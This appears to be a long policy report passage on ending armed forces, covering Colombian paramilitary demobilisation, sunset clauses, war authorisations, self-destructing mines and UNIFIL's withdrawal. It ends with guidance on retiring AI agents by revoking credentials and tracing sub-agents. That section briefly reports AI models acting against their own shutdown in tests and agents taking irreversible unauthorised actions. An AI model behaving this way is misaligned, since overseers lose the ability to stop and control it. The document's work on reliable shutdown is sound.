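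In May 2008 Uribe's government extradited 14 senior AUC leaders to the United States on drug charges, arguing that they had continued to commit crimes from prison. This made it harder for them to rebuild the AUC, but also harder for Colombian courts to hear what they knew about murders, money and political allies. The OAS had found 22 suspected successor units more than a year earlier, so the extraditions cannot explain why successor groups appeared. Many mid-level commanders also remained in Colombia.

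The government called the new groups "emerging criminal gangs", while many human rights organisations saw them as a new generation of paramilitaries. Garzón partly supports the government's view, because the monitors saw no new groups fighting the guerrillas and increasingly found traffickers working with them. Human Rights Watch counters that the new groups operated in many of the same regions as the AUC, used similar methods, and threatened trade unionists and the AUC's victims. For a government trying to retire a militia, though, the new groups' politics may matter less than the people, routes and income they inherited.

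By July 2009 the police counted more than 4,000 members in the successor groups, and some outside estimates reached 10,200. *Persistent Insecurity Challenges Impacting Defection Pathways Out of Armed and Criminal Groups* (Rivas, Olaya and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites military intelligence that the Clan del Golfo alone has more than 7,000. In UNIDIR's 2025 survey of people who had left Colombian armed groups, the average age was 29. A respondent of that age was about ten when the AUC finished demobilising, so no programme for former AUC members could have kept that person from joining an armed group.

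The government that took office in 2022 opened talks with the Clan del Golfo and several other groups under its Total Peace policy. Critics complained that armed groups used the ceasefires to strengthen their control of territory, and that the policy rewarded people who had rejected earlier agreements.

### Why some groups re-form

Nearly half of the AUC's 37 groups remilitarised within five years. The political scientist Sarah Zukerman Daly, in *Organized Violence after Civil War* (2016), argues that whether a group did so depended mainly on where it and its neighbours had recruited.

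When a group that recruited locally demobilises, most of its members stay in the area because they already live there. Its commanders can still find them, judge who would fight again and hear what neighbouring groups are doing. A group that brought in recruits from elsewhere loses them when they go home, which soon leaves its commanders with weak contacts and poor information.

Suppose two neighbouring rival militias have 1,000 fighters each. If both recruited locally, each might have 800 former members nearby after demobilising. Neither has gained an advantage and each knows roughly how strong the other is, so their leaders can reach an understanding and stay demobilised.

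If only one militia recruited locally, the balance might shift from 1,000 against 1,000 to 800 against 200. The stronger side's commanders could then take land and smuggling routes that their old rivals cannot defend. The weaker side's commanders may not realise how far they have fallen behind, and may refuse terms they ought to accept. If talks fail, the stronger side still has people to call up.

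In her summary for the Kellogg Institute, Daly reports that among the 37 groups, local groups with local neighbours were likely to demilitarise, while local groups with non-local neighbours tended to remilitarise powerfully. Non-local groups were more likely to disperse, and any return to arms by them was weak.

She combined statistics with surveys of former fighters, court testimony and more than 300 interviews. According to *Colombian Paramilitaries and Their Successor Groups* (Wilson, 2024), she also tested and rejected other explanations, such as terrain, military strength and access to resources. But 37 groups are too few to separate many causes statistically, so her argument depends heavily on the interviews.

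Wilson objects that Daly overlooks the successor groups' links with local elites. Colombia's National Centre for Historical Memory found that strong successor groups were more likely where the original paramilitaries had grown out of alliances with local landowners, soldiers and traffickers. Those paramilitaries may also have recruited locally, so it is hard to tell whether their former members or their former patrons did more to revive them.

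Medellín is a difficult case for the theory. Daly treats it as a success, because the government reintegrated the local fighters and no rival armed group remained nearby. But Human Rights Watch reported that successor groups continued to extort and kill people there, and that the city's homicide rate had nearly doubled in a year. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, because Medellín's main paramilitary group disarmed in 2003 and a five-year measure would exclude most of the rise in homicides.

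If Daly is right, a government should disband neighbouring groups at the same pace. If one is likely to scatter faster, police should move into its territory before the other group does. The governor of the mining district would therefore need to know where the neighbouring militia recruited its members, as well as how many rifles it has.

### Mid-level commanders and the FARC dissidents

Poverty and resentment cannot fully explain who returns to arms, because many poor and resentful former fighters do not. In *Violence in Post-Conflict Societies* (2011), a study of Sierra Leone and the Republic of Congo, Anders Themnér argues that somebody has to organise the fighters. A politician or warlord who wants armed men needs go-betweens whom the fighters know and trust, and former mid-level commanders are well placed to fill that role.

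Mid-level commanders may have more reason to return to arms than top leaders or foot soldiers do. A top leader might get a seat in parliament and a foot soldier can go back to farming, but a captain loses both his rank and his income. The carpentry course offered to his men is unlikely to make up for that. If he is respected locally, he could use his standing to run a cooperative or to raise a new unit, and his choice may depend on whether he feels safe.

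The FARC units that rejected the 2016 peace agreement and kept fighting became known as dissidents. Another dissident organisation, the Second Marquetalia, began in 2019 when Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiating team, announced his return to arms and accused the government of betraying the agreement. It was soon fighting the largest dissident organisation, the Central General Staff (EMC), over territory and illegal income. The EMC split into rival factions in 2025. The dissident groups may now have more than 5,000 members in total.

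Better reintegration could not have won over units that never laid down their arms, but the government could have sent troops and public services into the areas those units wanted to control. Keeping its promises might have had more effect on commanders who had signed the agreement and were still deciding whether to trust it.

### Why individuals go back

*Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (Kaplan and Nussio, 2018) matched a representative survey with police records to find out which former fighters had returned to crime or an armed group, so it did not have to rely on people admitting it. A return was most strongly correlated with antisocial personality traits, weak family ties, little education and the presence of criminal groups. However, police records miss people who avoid arrest, and the correlations do not prove that stronger family ties would keep someone out of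 crime.

*Recidivism Risks in the "Differential Assistance" Process for People Exiting Criminal Groups* (Downing, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) summarises research suggesting that motives vary by group. Former paramilitaries tended to follow the highest wage, even into illegal work, while former guerrillas with more education were less likely to return.

It is harder to show that former fighters draw each other back into crime. If two comrades both commit crimes, either could have influenced the other, or both may live in a town where crime has become profitable. Vásquez-Cortés (2024), in *Peer Effects and Recidivism*, therefore looked for a change that would tempt one man without directly affecting his comrade.

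Vásquez-Cortés used illegal gold mining to test whether former paramilitaries are influenced by their wartime peers. A rise in the world gold price makes crime more profitable in towns with many unlicensed mines, and Colombia produces too little gold to set that price. He followed the arrests of more than 16,000 former paramilitaries from 2013 to 2016, and counted two men as wartime peers if they had served in the same unit at the same rank for at least a year. If arrests rise with the gold price among men who live in towns without mines but have wartime peers in mining towns, those peers have probably influenced them.

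His model, in simplified form, treats a man's criminal activity *y* as:

*y* = *ηx* + *βY*

Here *x* is the change in gold income where he lives, *η* is its direct effect, *Y* is the average criminal activity of his wartime group, and *β* is the influence of that group. If *X* is the average change in gold income across the group, then *Y* = *ηX* / (1 − *β*). Putting this into the first equation gives:

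*y* = *ηx* + *θX*, where *θ* = *βη* / (1 − *β*)

He can estimate *η* and *θ* from the data and then calculate *β* as *θ* / (*θ* + *η*). For example, if *η* is 0.3 and *θ* is 0.2, *β* is 0.4. A rise in gold income that would cause 60 extra crimes if the men ignored each other would then cause 100, because 60 / (1 − 0.4) = 100.

Vásquez-Cortés found that local gold income and peers' crimes increased arrests. These effects came from crimes that people usually commit together, such as extortion. As a check, he linked men who had not served together and found that the gold price had no such effect through these false links. Estimated peer influence was about 35 per cent smaller among men who had spent one year together than among those who had spent four or five.

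The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The main results give an increase of 0.394 to 0.433 arrests when the group's average criminal activity rises by one standard deviation, while the article's introduction gives 0.484. If these are arrests per person, they are very large for a population in which police arrested only about 15 per cent of people in the years after demobilisation. The main analysis also covers only people whom police or citizens caught in the act. The peer effect was similar but no longer statistically significant when the analysis included all arrests for collective crimes.

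### Offers and threats

Colombia also has a programme called Differential Assistance for people who leave armed groups that are still active. In 2022 Downing and colleagues surveyed 50 participants, and half said someone had invited them to join or rejoin an armed group. Of those 25 people, 18 had been offered money and seven admitted being tempted. When the researchers asked all 50 what might make them return, 29 said nothing would. The most common reason among the others was to protect themselves.

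Of the 102 participants in the 2025 survey, 61 per cent had received an invitation and 44 per cent threats. Rivas and colleagues report that 42 per cent had moved home for their safety, and that one person surveyed in 2022 had since been murdered. Nearly half said they had been better off financially in the armed group. The programme's monthly allowance was worth about US$128, roughly a third of the minimum wage.

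The two surveys do not show that recruitment increased, because only seven people took part in both. They may understate the danger of recruitment, since some people had left the programme over security fears and others were too frightened to be interviewed. But members of a militia that has disbanded completely might receive fewer invitations than people whose old group is still recruiting.

The state can increase the danger to people who leave a group by asking them for information about it, because the group may attack them if it finds out. Participants told the researchers they did not know how long they had to keep cooperating. More than half of those surveyed in 2025 did not know what legal benefits the programme gave them. An official could at least tell them in writing what they must provide, what they will receive and when their obligation ends.

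### Which ties to break

Wartime friends can draw each other into crime. When Vásquez-Cortés simulated former fighters relying less on their wartime contacts, predicted arrests fell. He nevertheless advises against breaking every tie, because friendships and political networks can help people return to civilian life. He prefers giving former fighters new economic contacts outside their old units.

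Relocation does not fully protect participants in Differential Assistance. They often settle in large cities, but armed groups still find some of them by telephone or at home. Some share rooms with one another to save on rent, which makes them easier to identify. Moving can also separate participants from their families, and Kaplan and Nussio found that weak family ties were associated with a higher risk of returning to arms.

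Daly's theory gives another reason for caution, because the governor may create the imbalance that starts a new war if he disperses his own militia while the neighboring one stays together.

These risks are another reason to target the captains' control over money and work instead of separating everyone. The governor could also help the men find civilian employers near home. The prospect of future payments seemed to discourage mercenary work in Liberia, and it could help a man refuse an old comrade's offer. No study in Colombia has tested this combination, so the governor should check after six months whether the men still depend on their captains.

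### Warning signs and responses

Monitors looking for new armed groups can start with the places where the old group made its money. The OAS compared a map of Colombia's new groups with maps of coca crops and smuggling routes, and found that they clearly matched. A monitor who only counts former fighters in prison will notice a new group late.

| Warning sign | What it may mean | First response |
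|---|---|---|
| A unit or its captain misses the handover | Part of the force is staying armed, as the Cacique Pipintá Front did | Treat the unit as active and find out who supplies it |
| Someone still collects tolls on the old routes | A new group has taken over the income | Put police on the road and trace the money |
| Former fighters report job offers or threats | An armed group is recruiting | Protect or relocate them and look for the recruiter |
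| Several men leave for the same distant region | A trafficker may be hiring, as happened in Urabá | Find the employer and warn the authorities there |
| The price of an illegal product jumps | Crime pays better, and comrades elsewhere may follow | Offer work in the affected area and contact the men's wartime peers elsewhere |
| A neighbouring armed group breaks up faster | The balance of power is shifting | Send police into its territory before a rival arrives |

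Murders of former fighters also need prompt investigation. By October 2008, more than 1,200 demobilised AUC members had reportedly died, most of them by homicide. Some of the killings arose from disputes over territory or forced recruitment. A monitor who records such deaths only as ordinary crime may miss a new group's attempt to take over an area.

Residents often see these signs first, but they need a safe way to report them and someone who will act on their reports. Colombia's ombudsman had an early warning system for threats to civilians, but Human Rights Watch complained that the government was slow to fund it.

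Warnings about individuals will often be wrong. Suppose 50 of the mining militia's 1,000 former fighters are about to return to arms. Monitors flag 80 per cent of them, or 40 people, but also 10 per cent of the other 950, or 95 people. About 70 per cent of the people on their list would have no plan to return. If the governor arrested everyone on it, he would give 95 peaceful people a reason to seek their old captain's protection. A visit from a caseworker or an offer to relocate would do much less harm when the warning is false. Police can check a report that armed men have reopened a tollgate more easily than a warning about one person's plans, and the governor can send officers to close the tollgate once the report is confirmed.

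## Setting an end date before deployment

The governor would have less to watch for if, before raising the mining militia, he had decided how it would end. He could have limited its legal authority or its pay to one year, or issued it equipment that would stop working. With any of these, the militia would end by default, and anyone who wanted to keep it would have to act.

### Authority that lapses

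After its experience with the New Model Army, England's Parliament had good reason to fear a permanent army. In 1689 the Bill of Rights barred the crown from keeping one in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The first Mutiny Act, passed the same year, let courts martial punish mutiny and desertion, even with death, but it expired after about seven months. Parliament passed a new act almost every year until 1879. If it had refused, officers in England would have had to rely on the ordinary courts to punish deserters.

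Parliament let the Mutiny Act lapse between 1698 and 1702, after a war with France. The lapse made soldiers harder to discipline but did not disband the army. Parliament had to order most of the soldiers to disband, which left 7,000 in England. Later renewals became routine. They gave Parliament regular control over the army's size and discipline, but Britain still has an army, under a law that Parliament must renew at least every five years.

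The United States set no end date for its war on terrorism. The U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) became law a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those he determines were behind the attacks or harboured the attackers. Its stated purpose is to prevent them from committing any future terrorism against the United States, and nobody can certify that this has been achieved. In September, Bomboy (2026) reported in *Looking Back* that the law was still in force, five years after American troops left Afghanistan. He cites a 2021 study that found presidents had relied on it for operations in at least 22 countries. A bill to repeal it, introduced in December 2025, has made no progress in the House of Representatives.

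Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, argues that presidents have stretched the law beyond any reasonable reading. The Heritage Foundation, in *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars*, still regards it as the main legal basis for attacking al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The law professor Jack Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, thinks the law now matters less, partly because presidents claim broad power to use force under the Constitution. If he is right, an end date might only have led presidents to claim that power sooner.

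Without an end date, Congress can take decades to repeal a law whose purpose has plainly ended. It authorised war in 1991 to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, which they left that February, and again in 2002 to deal with Saddam Hussein, whom Iraq executed in 2006. The House first voted to repeal the 2002 law in 2019, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025), but both laws stayed in force until their repeal in December 2025. *Kaine & Young Applaud Bipartisan Bill to Formally End Iraq Wars*, from Tim Kaine's office, calls this the first repeal of such an authorisation in more than 50 years. An older authorisation, passed during the Cold War and covering the Middle East, is still in force, and KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization* describes an attempt to repeal it.

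A deadline also has to cut off something the force needs. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits fighting that Congress has not authorised to 60 days, plus 30 more if the president needs them to withdraw safely. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reported in September that the war with Iran had passed six months without an authorisation. The troops still had orders, pay and ammunition after the first 60 days. The House had voted 214 to 208 to end the war, but the Senate rejected the measure by 49 to 50. Opponents needed both houses to stop a war that should have needed both houses' approval to continue. Even that had not been enough in June, when Congress passed a similar resolution and President Trump ignored it.

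### Whether sunset clauses end anything

A sunset clause makes a law or agency expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed sunset laws for their agencies. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the results, found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended these laws, partly because reviewing agencies took a lot of time and closed few of them. Texas kept its system. Over more than four decades it has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, but most of those reviewed have survived, often with changes.

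Emergency powers have a similar record. In November 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to last six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. The US Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times, but they lapsed in March 2020 because Congress and the president could not agree on terms. Investigators could still use them in cases that had already begun.

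Measures with end dates are therefore usually renewed, but not always. It is unclear from these cases how much the dates themselves affected the outcome, because legislators tend to put end dates on measures they already doubt. Renewal may also be the right decision. The danger is renewal without scrutiny, which a legislature can make less likely by requiring evidence from outside the agency before each vote.

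### Money that runs out

The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the rule in *The Federalist* because it would force Congress to reconsider regularly, in public, whether to keep an army. Congress has never let the army's funding lapse permanently, and government lawyers have narrowed the rule. In 1948 the attorney general advised that it did not cover money for buying military aircraft.

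Funding limits have worked better against particular missions. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), Goldsmith credited them with forcing presidents to change missions in Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, and with playing a major part in ending the Vietnam War. Somalia is weaker evidence, because Congress cut off most funding after 31 March 1994, a date President Clinton had already chosen for the withdrawal. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that Democratic senators failed to stop the Iran war by resolution and are now considering using the government's funding bills instead.

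Cutting off an army's funding is dangerous if it also cuts off the soldiers' final pay, as Parliament learned from the New Model Army in 1647. A legislature can avoid this by letting the operating budget expire while keeping the money for back pay and discharge in a separate account. Cutting off funding does little against a force with its own income.

### Mines that disable themselves

Armies can scatter mines from artillery or aircraft, sometimes over ground they will never control. These mines can kill people for years after a war. In 1996, governments tried to limit the danger by amending a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the amendment took effect in December 1998. It regulates mines without banning them, though a separate treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the countries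 that have joined it.

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) requires two mechanisms in every anti-personnel mine that soldiers deliver remotely. The first blows the mine up after a set time. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a back-up that makes the mine permanently inoperable when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside fenced, marked and guarded areas. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

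For 10,000 activated mines, the limits work out as follows:

- mines left after 30 days: at most 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000
- mines still working after 120 days: at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
- share of the leftover mines on which the back-up may fail: 10 / 1,000 = 1 per cent

The back-up therefore has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000 mines that failed to explode. If it worked on only 90 per cent of them, 100 live mines would remain. A battery has the advantage of running down without a signal, much like an expiring credential that a company gives an AI agent. But the 990 disabled mines still contain explosive, and a clearance team may be unable to tell them from the ten live ones, so it has to treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

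These percentages are design standards, and performance in war may be worse. The largest test came in the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counted 117,634 self-destructing American mines, about 28,000 of them anti-personnel. Crews had set them to explode after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99 per cent of such mines self-destruct on time. At that rate, only about 12 should have failed.

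A contractor who cleared one sector of Kuwait reported a very large number of unexploded American mines and cluster bomblets. In reports after the war, the Pentagon also said that mines and other scattered munitions had failed more often than expected. The Pentagon replied that the GAO auditors' draft contained factual errors and relied on assertion and speculation. GAO accepted that some details needed clarifying, but noted that the Pentagon had offered no figures of its own.

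The contractor's finding cannot be compared with the protocol's limits on failure rates, because it combined mines with bomblets and may have included mines that never became active, whereas the protocol counts only activated ones. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, although 46 casualties came from unidentified mines. The Pentagon's figure still looks far too optimistic. A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch in the 1990s that many officers had privately said they would never use scattered mines where their own troops were operating, because they did not trust the mines to destroy themselves.

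As a backup to the mechanisms, the protocol requires whoever lays the mines to record their number, type, estimated location and self-destruct time, and whoever controls the ground to clear what remains once the fighting ends.

### The UN force in Lebanon

A mine set to self-destruct after 48 hours will do so even if the battle lasts a week. The United Nations Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has a similar problem, because its mandate ends on 31 December 2026 with its task unfinished.

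The Security Council created the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) in 1978 to oversee an Israeli withdrawal. After the 2006 war, it added the task of helping to keep Hezbollah from building up military sites in the south. The Council renewed the force for 47 years, then voted in August 2025 to extend the mandate one last time. The Times of Israel's *UNIFIL confirms it will start leaving south Lebanon when mandate ends* (2026) reports that the end date did not change, although Lebanon wanted the force to stay. War broke out again in March 2026. Israeli troops now occupy nearly 6 per cent of Lebanon, according to UA.News' *UN mission in Lebanon to end peacekeeping operations on Dec. 31*, and Hezbollah is still armed.

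UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon, will end its patrols and general monitoring of the ceasefire at the end of the year. Libnanews' *UNIFIL* explains that the force then has up to a year to withdraw. During that time it can protect its own staff and sites, watch the area around them, and, where it has the means, help protect civilians and deliveries of aid. Administrators will settle its contracts and accounts separately. About 7,500 soldiers have to leave, at roughly 1,000 a month. UNIFIL must also return its positions to the Lebanese authorities, but most are in areas where Israeli forces operate and the Lebanese army does not, so some handovers may take place only on paper.

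The Security Council has not said who will monitor southern Lebanon after UNIFIL leaves, and Kossaify's *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission* (2026) found no announcement of a replacement. On 20 November, Naharnet's *UN reaffirms support for force in southern Lebanon* (2026) reported that all 15 members had reaffirmed support for UNIFIL, but that the Council's president would not say whether that support extended beyond December. The Council could give more work to a small group of UN observers already in Lebanon.

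Israel has long argued that UNIFIL failed, because Hezbollah built extensive military sites near the border while peacekeepers patrolled there. If the force could never have stopped this, keeping it until the job was done would have meant keeping it indefinitely. But UNIFIL also monitored and reported on both sides, and Israel and Lebanon still have no agreed verifier for Hezbollah's disarmament. The Council had 16 months to arrange a replacement for at least the monitoring and reporting. Failing to do so seems a worse mistake than setting the date. The Council could still extend the mandate, but any permanent member could veto the extension.

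### Ending by date or by condition

Everyone can see when a date has passed, and nobody has to certify it. But the date may arrive while the force is still needed, and an enemy who knows the date can wait for it to pass. A condition, such as six months without an attack on the mine road, fits the task better, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. The PKK is still waiting for such a judgement from Turkey's security council. If the militia's captains supply the evidence, they may keep finding new threats.

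The governor could combine the two. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the road will be safe within 12 months, 80 per cent within 18 and 90 per cent within 24. A fixed term of 12 months would have a 40 per cent chance of ending the militia too early. A term of 24 months would reduce that chance to 10 per cent, but would often keep the militia long after it was needed.

He could instead give it 12 months and allow two six-month extensions, each only if police records show the road is still unsafe. The militia would then last 12 months in 60 per cent of cases, 18 months in 20 per cent and 24 months in the remaining 20 per cent. Its average life would be 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.2 × 24 = 15.6 months, and the risk of ending it too early would still be one in ten.

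The captains could spoil this by staging attacks before each review. They would gain at most a year if the governor held to the 24-month limit. He should train the police to take over guarding the road well before then, because he will be tempted to break the limit if nobody else can do the job.

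## Retiring deployed AI agents

A company can set an end date for an AI agent by giving it a credential that expires. But work the agent started may continue after that date, because the agent may have passed tasks and permissions to other software. To retire the agent, the company has to trace everything that can still act on the agent's behalf.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, checks them against a database and sends payment orders to the bank. It passes foreign invoices to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that works with permissions the first one gives it. The company then buys a new accounting system and no longer needs either agent. An orderly retirement would go roughly as follows.

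| Step | What the company does | Evidence it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agent and its owner | Lists the agent, its sub-agents and their credentials, and names the person responsible | An inventory entry and a signed decision to retire the agent |
| Map dependants | Finds the people and systems that use the agent's output | A list of dependants, with a replacement for each |
| Stop new work | Closes the intake and blocks new delegation | A test invoice that the intake rejected, with the time |
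| Clear the queue | Finishes, cancels or reassigns each waiting job | A list showing the outcome of every job |
| Revoke authority | Withdraws every credential, including those of sub-agents, and refuses new ones | A refusal from each service when someone tries the old credentials |
| Keep records | Copies logs, instructions and decisions to an archive | An archive that the agent cannot alter |
| Remove identity and stored state | Deletes accounts, memory and schedules | A deletion record from each system |
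| Confirm that nothing runs | Watches for activity and charges | A report by someone outside the team that ran the agent |

If the agent is paying fraudsters, the company should revoke the agent's authority first and deal with the queue afterwards. Otherwise, it is better to stop giving the agent new work before revoking its authority, because cutting it off halfway through a batch can leave some suppliers paid and others unpaid, with nobody sure which.

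### Finding the agent, its owner and its dependants

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that people in most organisations now use AI agents without approval, and that directors are often unaware. They give no measurement and are promoting a legal registry for agents. Still, a company should not rely on its official list of agents alone. It can also look for them in its bills from AI providers and its records of who has issued keys to what.

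Even a known agent can be hard to pick out in the logs. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an advisory paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that agents' actions often can't be told apart from those of the people they work for. If the invoice agent logs in as Maria from accounts, its payments appear in the logs as hers. The company also can't cut off the agent's login without cutting off Maria's.

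Giving each agent its own key avoids this. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, an AI company, recommends separate keys in IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* because using them also lets a company see which agent is running up charges. He has used a credential manager that gives agents access on demand without showing them the key. This could also give the company a single place to cut off access.

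The inventory should record the agent's model, tools, credentials and sub-agents, and name a person with the authority to shut the agent down. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that every consequential action should be traceable to the person who delegated it, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. It concludes that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

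A name in an inventory does not settle who is legally liable. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They also argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent whose authority could not be revoked, because agents have already taken irreversible actions that nobody authorised. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, may show how courts judge an AI company's safeguards, though it concerns the development and testing of models more than their retirement.

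*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a small trial of an agent inventory on Amazon's agent platform. The researchers registered six agents, each with its model, location and four tools, and added a rule to flag any agent that had not been evaluated within seven days. They evaluated all six in time, so the rule apparently had nothing to flag. The trial shows that the platform can hold these records, but not that the rule would flag an abandoned agent or detect an unregistered one.

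The company also needs to know who will notice when the agent stops. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, told IT Brew that companies should review an agent's last 60 days of activity, including what triggers it and which other agents it interacts with. He also suggests mapping the systems it affects, planning a replacement and expecting extra work for support staff. A 60-day review could miss a job that runs only at the end of a quarter or tax year, so the company should also check the agent's schedule and ask the people who receive its output. Bourgault's advice is sensible, but he offers no data on whether it prevents failures.

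### Stopping work and revoking authority

Closing the agent's intake keeps out new invoices but leaves the payments already in the queue. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents, requires revocation to stop new delegated work and to specify what happens to operations under way. It also separates an agent's identity from its running copies, so that the agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority. As a result, stopping one copy does not prevent another from starting under the same identity.

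Stop controls may also fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the controls in six widely used open-source agent frameworks did not reliably prevent effects after a stop. Some AI models have also acted against their own shutdown in researchers' tests, so a company should not rely on an agent to cooperate or on its report that it has stopped.

It is safer to withdraw the credentials at the services that accept them, such as the bank and the supplier database. The company also has to remove any settings that make one platform trust another's logins. Will Pocknell of Insight, another technology services company, gives IT Brew the example of an agent whose identity is in Microsoft's Entra system but which can use Google's cloud because of a setting on Google's side. If the company forgets to remove that setting, it leaves a route into the cloud.

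#### A timing example

Suppose the company withdraws the invoice agent's authority at 12:00. The sub-agent holds a token, a temporary credential, that is valid until 12:50. A job in the queue will start at 12:30 and can obtain another token that lasts an hour, so the old authority lasts until 13:30. If the company stops the token service from issuing new tokens at 12:00, the job cannot obtain one and the authority ends at 12:50.

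The company could end it sooner by telling the bank to reject the token that the sub-agent already holds. If the bank takes two minutes to apply the instruction, the authority ends at 12:02. At one payment a minute, the results are:

| What the company does at 12:00 | Old authority ends | Payments possible after 12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws only the main agent's credential | 13:30 | 90 |
| Also refuses new tokens | 12:50 | 50 |
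| Also has the bank reject existing tokens | 12:02 | 2 |

The 13:30 figure holds only if the 12:30 job is the last one. If that job can schedule another before its token expires, and the new job can get its own token, the authority has no fixed end.

Shorter-lived tokens would help when the company cannot reach every service. If tokens lasted five minutes and nobody could renew them after 12:00, the agent's authority would end by 12:05. But South points out that a long task may outlast its first token, so the agent would need a secure way to get another. Frequent renewals also make the agent dependent on the token service, so a brief fault there could stop it mid-task.

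#### Sub-agents

A sub-agent may create sub-agents of its own, so the company may have a whole tree of permissions to revoke. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Amazon, describes a working system in which a new sub-agent never starts with wider permissions than its parent. This limits how much authority the company must find and revoke.

When someone retires an agent in L3M, the system also retires its sub-agents, starting with the deepest, so that no sub-agent stays active after its parent has gone. If a system lets parents keep delegating during this process, they could create new sub-agents as fast as the company removes the old ones. The company should therefore block new delegation at the top before it starts removing agents at the bottom.

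### Revocation and deprovisioning

Revoking an agent withdraws only its permission to act, whereas deprovisioning it permanently removes its identity, its entitlements (the list of what that identity may use) and its stored state. South similarly distinguishes ending an active session from permanently removing the identity and entitlements.

A company needs to both revoke the invoice agent's credentials and delete its account. Revoking the credentials alone leaves the account in place, and an administrator or an intruder could issue it a new key months later. If the company only deletes the account, an existing token may continue to work at a service that does not check whether the account still exists.

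L3M also separates the two steps, which it calls "retiring" and "collecting" an agent. Retiring an agent deletes its working directory and the record that grants its authority, so nothing can run as that agent again. Collecting it, which happens later, deletes its inbox, its own copy of its instructions and the record of which files it could change. Neither step deletes the log of what the agent did.

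How much a company should delete is less clear. Bourgault advises companies to deactivate an agent without fully removing it, and to archive its prompts and knowledge base so they can restore it quickly. Pocknell, in the same IT Brew article, describes a clean-up that leaves almost no trace of the agent.

The company could keep the invoice agent restorable for 30 days while it checks that the new accounting system works, and then delete everything except the records. During those 30 days it has only paused the agent, so someone should be responsible for the archive and the deletion date. Deleting the agent leaves the underlying AI model in place, since many other agents may run on it.

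The records should show what the agent paid, who authorised it, how each queued job ended and who carried out the retirement. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* similarly requires an agent's termination to produce a record of its final state, with evidence, instead of just deleting the process. The company must save these records before it deletes the agent's memory, because it may need them to answer a supplier's complaint a year later.

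Revocation and deprovisioning cannot recall what the agent has already sent outside the company. An email stays in the recipient's inbox, and a payment that the bank has accepted will normally go through. L3M can restore files that an agent changed on its own machine, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot undo a web request. If the invoice agent paid the wrong supplier at 11:59, the company has to use a person or another system to ask for the money back.

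### Proving that the agent has stopped

The company can test that every service refuses the old credentials and watch for new charges or log entries. It should watch for at least as long as the interval between runs of the agent's least frequent job, which is three months for a quarterly job. These checks cover only the services that someone thought to include.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out what a stronger proof would require. It describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and detects that its process has exited. But before the shutdown, the task had placed a message in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside service. A remote worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction, even though all the controller's observations were accurate.

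Deleting the remote worker might be wrong too, because it may have valid authority from another source. If either the purchasing or the finance department can authorise the worker alone, it can continue under finance after purchasing withdraws, but if it needs both, it has to stop. Zhu and Wang let such work continue only after it formally switches to authority independent of the authority the company is retiring.

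#### How the protocol works

The protocol starts by retiring the original grant of authority with a permanent ledger entry. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permissions under that grant. The entry does not stop an action that already has permission, so each outside service must also install a "fence", a rule that rejects any later attempt to act under the old grant.

The services then report any unfinished work and account for actions they accepted before their fences were in place. They also record every task passed between them, and the sender's record must match a record of the task's final outcome. Without this check, two services could each report an empty queue while a message was still travelling between them.

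A verifier combines the reports and concludes that the old authority has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that the evidence is insufficient. If a service fails to reply, the answer stays at "insufficient" however long the company waits. Many controllers might treat the silence as success, especially after a day or two.

#### What Zhu and Wang prove, assume and test

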